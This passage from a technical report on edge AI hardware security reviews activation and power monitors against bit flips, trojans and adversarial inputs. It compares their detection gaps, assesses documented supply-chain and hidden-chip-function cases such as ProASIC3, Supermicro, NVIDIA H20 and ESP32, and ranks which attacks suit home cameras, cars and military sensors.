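A monitor can also check the network's activations directly. *TERMon* (Sateesan and Dushku, 2026) tracks eight simple statistics, including the spread of the input values, the largest activation in a later layer and the gap between the two highest class probabilities. Sateesan and Dushku recorded the normal range of each statistic for each class, using 50,000 normal images. The monitor flags any image with at least one statistic out of range.

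The decision circuit, built on an FPGA, used 7% of the look-up tables and took two clock cycles. The board's processor ran the model and calculated the statistics, so those figures don't include that work.

The monitor was tested on 18 versions of a CIFAR-10 classifier damaged by random bit flips in the 32-bit weights. Eight versions kept their accuracy, and the monitor flagged only about 1% of their images, the same as for the undamaged model. The other ten lost 50 to 74 percentage points of accuracy, and the monitor flagged between 66.5% and 100% of their images. The experiment gives no useful detection rate for 8-bit integer weights because random flips did so little harm to them.

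Sateesan and Dushku's monitor flagged only 1.3% of successful adversarial images made with the fast-gradient method and 16.1% of those made with projected gradient descent. AdvScan caught nearly all such attacks from power use alone, without the direct access to output probabilities that the monitor had. The models and measurements differ, so the results don't contradict each other, but the gap is a good reason to repeat the AdvScan experiment independently.

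At ten decisions a second, the monitor's false-alarm rate of 1.03% would produce about 8,900 flags a day. Damaged weights affect many images, so the device can wait for several flags before raising an alarm. Sateesan and Dushku calculate that requiring four flags in six images would cause one false alarm per 9.2 million images, or about one every eleven days. This rule would still have a 93.6% chance of detecting the least obvious harmful damage within twelve images. The calculation assumes that flags occur independently, so one difficult scene lasting several frames could cause many more false alarms. Waiting for several flags also doesn't help against a single adversarial image.

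Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *BARE-AI*, designed counters inside the accelerator that record similar statistics for every layer. A small classifier uses these statistics to detect flipped weight bits, and the system then resets extreme weights in each affected layer to that layer's average. They report up to 98% detection accuracy on vision models, with less than 4% extra area, less than 3% extra energy and about 10% more delay.

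Rahaman and colleagues report accuracy and hardware costs for different versions of the detector. They measured accuracy with a group of large classifiers, emulating the counters in software on a desktop graphics card, but estimated the costs by synthesising a much smaller neural network that would run on the chip. They also concede that a hardware trojan could bypass any monitor on the same chip.

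Simpler readings can show what kind of program a machine is running. *Enhancing Edge AI System Security with a Stacked Hardware Security Controller* (2026) used power, processor activity and data traffic to distinguish six workloads, including inference, model training and a Rowhammer attack. Power reached 349 watts during training, far more than a small edge device uses. A trojan that changes one logit would look like normal inference, and according to the paper, such readings may miss silent backdoors.

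### Designs that exist only as proposals

*Secure eFPGA-Enabled Edge LLM Inference* (Das, Khan and colleagues, 2026) proposes adding a small reconfigurable block to chips that run language models. The block could encrypt memory, check data integrity and monitor the rest of the chip, and the manufacturer could update it after the sale. The paper rates the drawbacks and benefits only as low, medium or high. It assumes that the block is trustworthy even if the rest of the chip is not. That assumption is easier to justify if the manufacturer loads the block's configuration after fabrication, because the foundry then doesn't know what the block will do.

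In *3D Guard-Layer*, Kurshan, Xie and Franzon (2025) propose stacking a second layer of silicon on the main chip to run separate "shadow" models. These could use different sensors and take over if the main model failed. They estimate that the layer would add 3.75% to the manufacturing cost of the more expensive edge systems and close to 60% to that of the cheapest. They give no measured detection rates. A shadow model would avoid the problem of identical altered chips only if its layer had a different design and supplier.

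### Checking the answer against a second sensor

A plausibility check compares the model's answer with other evidence about the scene. Kurshan and colleagues suggest comparing sensors such as cameras and accelerometers, and a car could also compare its camera with radar. This can catch a wrong answer whatever caused it, provided the second sensor measures something relevant. For example, radar can detect an obstacle that the camera missed, but it can't confirm the number on a speed limit sign.

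The protection two sensors provide depends on what the device does when they disagree. Suppose a car has two independent sensors that each miss 1% of real obstacles and report an obstacle in 1% of empty scenes. If the car brakes when either sensor reports an obstacle, it misses 0.01% of obstacles but brakes in about 2% of empty scenes. If it brakes only when both do, it misses about 2% of obstacles but brakes in 0.01% of empty scenes. Braking on either report therefore helps only against attacks that hide an obstacle, and requiring both helps only against attacks that insert a false one.

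### Which gaps remain

A manufacturer could combine these defences, but each combination leaves gaps, and the false alarms from its detectors add up. Authentication and hashing protect whatever weights the manufacturer loads, even if they already contain a backdoor. Recomputing the answer on clean hardware would reveal HAMLOCK or LATCH on any image it checked, but it wouldn't reveal a backdoor in the weights, because the doctored model gives the same wrong answer on clean hardware.

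In the table, "untested" means that the studies discussed above give no detection rate for that attack.

| Defence | Weights changed in memory | Trojan in the accelerator | Brief fault | Backdoor in the supplied model | Adversarial input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticated memory | Yes | No | Only in data being read | No | No |
| Regular hash of the weights | Yes, after a delay | No | No | No | No |
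| Repeat on the same circuit | No | Rarely | Yes, unless the attacker repeats the fault | No | No |
| Independent recomputation | Yes, with its own copy of the weights | On images it checks | On images it checks | No | No |
| Activation statistics | Most harmful changes to 32-bit weights | Untested | Untested | Untested | Few |
| Power signature | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Nearly all, in one study |
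| Second sensor | If it contradicts the answer | If it contradicts the answer | If it contradicts the answer | If it contradicts the answer | If it contradicts the answer |
| **Gap with all combined** | Changes made before the first tag or hash | Rare triggers on unchecked images | Repeated faults on unchecked images | Wrong answers that the second sensor can't contradict | Inputs that also imitate normal power use and agree with the second sensor |

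## How likely these attacks are in practice

Hardware trojans are likely in edge devices only if an attacker can enter the supply chain or reach the device, learn enough about the model, keep the change from being found, and gain something that an ordinary software break-in would not provide. If any of these conditions is not met, the attack is either impossible or not worth the trouble.

### Getting into the supply chain

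Altering a circuit requires access to design files that companies guard, and a supplier caught altering one could lose its business. Warnecke and colleagues' programmable trojan also requires someone to reach the device after the sale. They accept that this attack takes significant capabilities but argue that states and multinational corporations have them. One rogue participant is often enough to insert the trojan, and different people can carry out the later stages without knowing the earlier ones in detail. Warnecke and colleagues also cite European and American laws that subsidise domestic chipmaking as a response to unverifiable hardware, although those laws have economic aims too.

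People have interfered with hardware on its way to customers. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that the US National Security Agency intercepted network equipment in transit and installed hidden firmware. In 2008, the FBI reported about 3,500 counterfeit Cisco network components in the United States, some in military and government systems.

The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026) describes a suspected AI chip smuggling ring that allegedly replaced NVIDIA's labels on shipments with a fake company name. According to The Standard's *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips* (2026), NVIDIA's chief executive blamed a complicated supply chain, in which computer makers combine the chips with other firms' parts before selling the machines.

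These cases are evidence that outsiders can gain access to finished goods. The agency changed firmware, the counterfeiters copied parts, and the smugglers allegedly changed labels. None of the cases involved altering a circuit before manufacture, which requires a different kind of access.

Attackers have had more success with software tools. In late 2022, someone uploaded a malicious package to Python's public package index under the same name as a component of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning framework. Smith and Ingram explain that the standard installer preferred the public copy, which then sent users' files to the attacker. The package did not alter models or circuits, but an attacker who can slip code into a developer's tools is close to the position that FINN-Tro requires. The first premise is therefore easier to accept for a compromised compiler than for a foundry.

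### Learning about the model

A foundry usually doesn't know which model a chip will run. Warnecke and colleagues give Google's TPU and Apple's Neural Engine as examples of accelerators designed independently of the models they will later run. Without knowing the model, a foundry can't calculate which weights to change to make a car misread stop signs.

Trojans that need no knowledge of the model, or whose backdoor is added after the sale, avoid this problem but have other drawbacks. A manufacturer that loads the model onto the chip doesn't have the problem. The second premise is therefore plausible for an integrator but much less plausible for a foundry that makes general-purpose chips.

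### Staying hidden

Even if a trojan passes every test before sale, the attacker can't remove it afterwards the way an intruder can delete malicious software. Every altered chip remains as evidence, and one careful examination could expose the whole production run.

However, finding a suspicious circuit doesn't prove that anyone meant harm. A supplier can say it was left over from testing, and that may be true. The FPGA dispute described below shows how hard it can be for outsiders to determine intent, even after researchers have found the circuit and worked out how to use it.

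### Doing better than a software break-in

The fourth premise is the weakest for most products. Smith and Ingram of Sandia National Laboratories judge that attacks on the software around a model are often more practical than mathematically calculated ones, if the attacker has access. In the small classifier, an intruder who controls the program that reads the scores can replace "stop" with "go" without a trigger pattern, a gradient or any knowledge of the weights. The attacker in Warnecke and colleagues' scenario may reach the car through a remote update or a workshop visit, and either might also let the attacker change the car's software.

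A trojan has two advantages over that simpler attack. It leaves the stored model and software unchanged, so it survives reinstallation and passes cryptographic checks. If a printed pattern triggers it, the attacker also needs no network connection to use it. These advantages matter most when the target is isolated, its owner checks the software carefully, and the attacker is willing to wait years for one valuable error. Few criminals have such a target, but a state might.

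### The backdoor in a military-grade FPGA

The best-documented case on a real chip is the ProASIC3, an FPGA that Actel (later acquired by Microsemi) designed in 2002 and launched in 2005. Actel advertised the chip as highly secure and said that nobody could read back the configuration of a programmed device. Skorobogatov and Woods (2012), in *Breakthrough silicon scanning discovers backdoor in military chip*, reported a hidden function that could read it back.

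The researchers started with the chip's JTAG port, the standard connection for testing circuits. They collected its commands from the maker's programming files, tried undocumented ones and measured the chip's power use to tell their functions apart. A key protected the function they were looking for, and they extracted the key with a more sensitive form of power analysis. The function is part of the silicon, so no update can remove it.

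Skorobogatov and Woods distinguished this function from ordinary test commands, which many manufacturers leave undocumented. They called it a backdoor because it gave access to a customer's protected design, which was supposed to be impossible. They also found other hidden commands but did not call them backdoors.

Microsemi replied that the researchers had found an internal test facility. According to eeNews Europe's *Microsemi tackles FPGA security worries*, the company said it had disabled the facility in all shipped devices, and that entering it on a programmed chip required the customer's passcode. Skorobogatov maintains on his web page, *Latest news on my Hardware Security Research*, that the extracted key works even if the user has locked the chip with a different key. He adds that Microsemi later confirmed the function was the factory test interface.

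Press reports presented the finding as Chinese sabotage. Errata Security's *Bogus story* (2012) objected that there was no evidence of Chinese involvement or malice, and that adding such a complex function during manufacture would be extremely difficult. It conceded that a factory might more easily re-enable an existing function by flipping a bit. Skorobogatov says he never accused China. If the function is the maker's own test interface, as Microsemi reportedly confirmed, nothing supports the claim of sabotage.

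The function was deliberate and hidden, but nobody has shown that it was malicious, so it does not meet this report's definition of a hardware trojan. Amgain and colleagues nevertheless cite it as a real-world precedent for their attack. It supports part of their case, because a powerful undocumented function stayed out of public view for about seven years in a chip sold for its security, but it is not an example of a supplier sabotaging a customer's product.

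### Later claims about servers, AI chips and radio chips

In 2018, Bloomberg reported that Chinese spies had hidden tiny components on server circuit boards in an attack that reached almost 30 American companies, including Apple and Amazon. Apple, Amazon and the board maker, Supermicro, denied the report. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre and the US Department of Homeland Security said they had no reason to doubt the denials. Bloomberg stood by its story, but nobody has publicly produced an altered board. An extra component on a board should be easier to find than extra gates inside a chip, which makes the lack of an altered board stronger evidence against the story.

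China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA in the summer of 2025 over the H20, a data-centre chip made for the Chinese market. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes the regulator as saying US experts had revealed location tracking and remote shutdown functions in NVIDIA's chips. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, NVIDIA denies that its chips contain any of the three and argues that a built-in shutdown function would be a permanent weakness for hackers to exploit.

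The accusation came while US politicians were considering a law to require location checks in exported chips. *China Investigates NVIDIA's H20 Chips for Surveillance Risks* (Ticong, 2025) suggests that this proposal helped provoke China's suspicion. In late 2026, NVIDIA said it would require some data centres outside the United States to use a tracking tool, according to The Korea Times. This openly announced requirement doesn't confirm that the company hid anything in the H20 a year earlier. Even if the accusation were true, tracking or disabling a chip is different from making the model it runs give wrong answers.

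The radio-chip dispute concerned the ESP32, an Espressif chip common in cheap smart-home products. In March 2025, the Spanish security firm Tarlogic announced that it had found undocumented commands in the chip and called them a backdoor. Espressif replied that they were debugging commands that could not by themselves be triggered remotely, and promised an update to remove access to them. Tarlogic then changed its description to a "hidden feature".

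| Case | Confirmed | Disputed or unproven | Refuted or withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProASIC3, 2012 | A hidden test function exists | Whether it bypasses the customer's security by design | That a Chinese factory inserted it |
| Server boards, 2018 | Nothing | That spies added components | Nothing conclusively |
| NVIDIA H20, 2025 | The regulator summoned the company | That the chip hides tracking or shutdown functions | Nothing conclusively |
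| ESP32, 2025 | Undocumented commands exist | How useful they are to an intruder already on the device | That they are a backdoor |

None of these cases is a confirmed trojan in a machine-learning accelerator. Amgain and colleagues had good reason to cite one if they knew of it, but they cite the FPGA and secure boot modules instead and acknowledge that incidents on accelerators have not been widely observed.

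### What the lack of reports can show

The lack of public reports is stronger evidence against an attack if its use would probably have become public. Suppose someone starts with a 10% belief that a certain kind of trojan is in use. If its use would have had a 90% chance of becoming public by now, the lack of reports should lower that belief to about 1%. If the chance was 5%, the belief should fall only to about 9.5%. An attack designed to avoid notice is closer to the second case, but its stealth isn't a reason to raise the estimate above 10%.

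Repeated use makes an accelerator trojan more likely to be discovered. If each use had an independent 2% chance of leading to discovery, 100 uses would have an 87% chance. The lack of reports is therefore fairly good evidence that criminals don't routinely use these trojans, but weak evidence that no state is keeping one in reserve.

How hard it would be to trace a HAMLOCK failure depends on what the device records. Amgain and colleagues argue that the failure would look like a random hardware glitch and be nearly impossible to trace. But an investigator with the stored image and the original chip could tell the two apart by running the image again, because the basic trojan would produce the same wrong answer each time, whereas a random glitch would rarely recur. A trojan with a timer might not repeat its error, and a cheap camera may not store the image.

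Few people may also be looking for these attacks. Huckelberry and colleagues counted about 347 publications on very small machine-learning devices between 2015 and 2023, and only nine dealt with security. The count covers research papers rather than incident investigations, but a field with so little security research probably has few people examining failed devices for sabotage.

### Attacks on cameras, sensors and running chips

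Researchers have tested adversarial inputs on commercial products, with mixed results. Besides the patches that fooled one of four production cars, the security firm McAfee reported in 2020 that a strip of tape on a 35 mph sign made a 2016 Tesla read it as 85 mph. Mobileye, which supplied the camera system, replied that a person could misread the altered sign too, which would make it more a misleading sign than an adversarial input.

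Criminals have committed fraud by replacing a camera's images. In a Shanghai case that became public in 2021, prosecutors said two people had bought photographs of strangers and turned them into videos of moving faces. A modified phone sent the videos to a government face-recognition system instead of images from its own camera, and the pair used the stolen identities to issue fake tax invoices worth about 500 million yuan. They tampered with the sensor and didn't need to calculate a perturbation. The model may have worked perfectly, because it recognised the faces it received.

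Armies have long used decoys and camouflage, and some now have reason to use them against image-recognition software. Satellite photographs from 2023 showed Russian bombers with car tyres laid across their wings. In 2024, an official at US Central Command said that tyres make it harder for computer vision to identify an aircraft. Other observers thought the tyres were protection against drones, so their purpose remains uncertain. Militaries also routinely jam and falsify satellite navigation signals, which tampers with sensors but does not attack a neural network.

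Criminals have also used fault injection. In the 1990s, pirates used voltage and clock glitches against pay-television smartcards because one successful attack could provide a lot of free television. The attacks on neural networks described earlier, however, come from laboratories. Rowhammer looks especially unattractive for attacking neural networks, since a single bit flip could take days in experiments cited by Warnecke and colleagues.

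### Which attacks suit which target

The ranks below run from 1 (most likely) to 5 (least likely). They are judgements about an attacker's options, because the evidence above is too limited to estimate incident rates.

| Attack | Access | Skill and cost | Reliability | Home camera | Car | Military sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered scene | Anyone the camera can see | Low for tape or decoys, higher for a calculated patch | Low on most production cars tested | 2 | 1 | 1 |
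| False images sent to the processor | The camera cable or internal network | Moderate | High in tests | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Doctored model, update or toolchain | A software supplier or update channel | Moderate | High once installed | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Injected fault | Usually very close to the chip | High skill, with equipment from about $30 to $100,000 | Varies widely between chips | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Hardware trojan | The circuit before use | Very high | High in some tests, unproven in use | 5 | 4 | 3 |

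An attacker gains little from compromising a single cheap home camera, so the best method is one that reaches thousands at once, such as a malicious update. Among attacks that need physical contact, Huckelberry and colleagues rate overwriting the device's memory as more severe than fault injection because it is less complex. A burglar has little reason to use a laser or an adversarial patch, since a hood hides a face and costs almost nothing. A manufacturer that wanted to spy on its customers could do so through the firmware, without altering the chip.

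The most likely attack on a car is altering the scene around it, because anyone can do this anonymously and try again on the next vehicle. Attackers would probably do it for mischief, and most attempts will probably fail. A thief would gain more from sending false images over the car's internal network, which could stop a chosen car, but would first have to take over another computer in it. Doctored updates could affect a whole fleet, though the attacker would have to get them past the manufacturer's checks. A trojan could do the same, but only a very patient and well-funded attacker would choose it. Injecting a fault into a moving car is harder still, because the equipment has to stay close to the chip.

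With a military sensor, the enemy already controls much of what the camera sees, so decoys and camouflage remain the obvious choice. They are cheap, and deceiving the sensor even once may save an aircraft. Doctored models and trojans rank higher here than tampering with the camera cable because an attacker can plant them long before the sensor reaches a guarded site. Errata Security points out that armed forces use many commercial parts, so a supplier could reach a military device without working for the military. The doctored model ranks above the trojan because it costs less, but the order would reverse if the military trained and checked its own models. Fault injection comes last because an enemy close enough to disturb the chip at the right moment could usually disable or steal the sensor.
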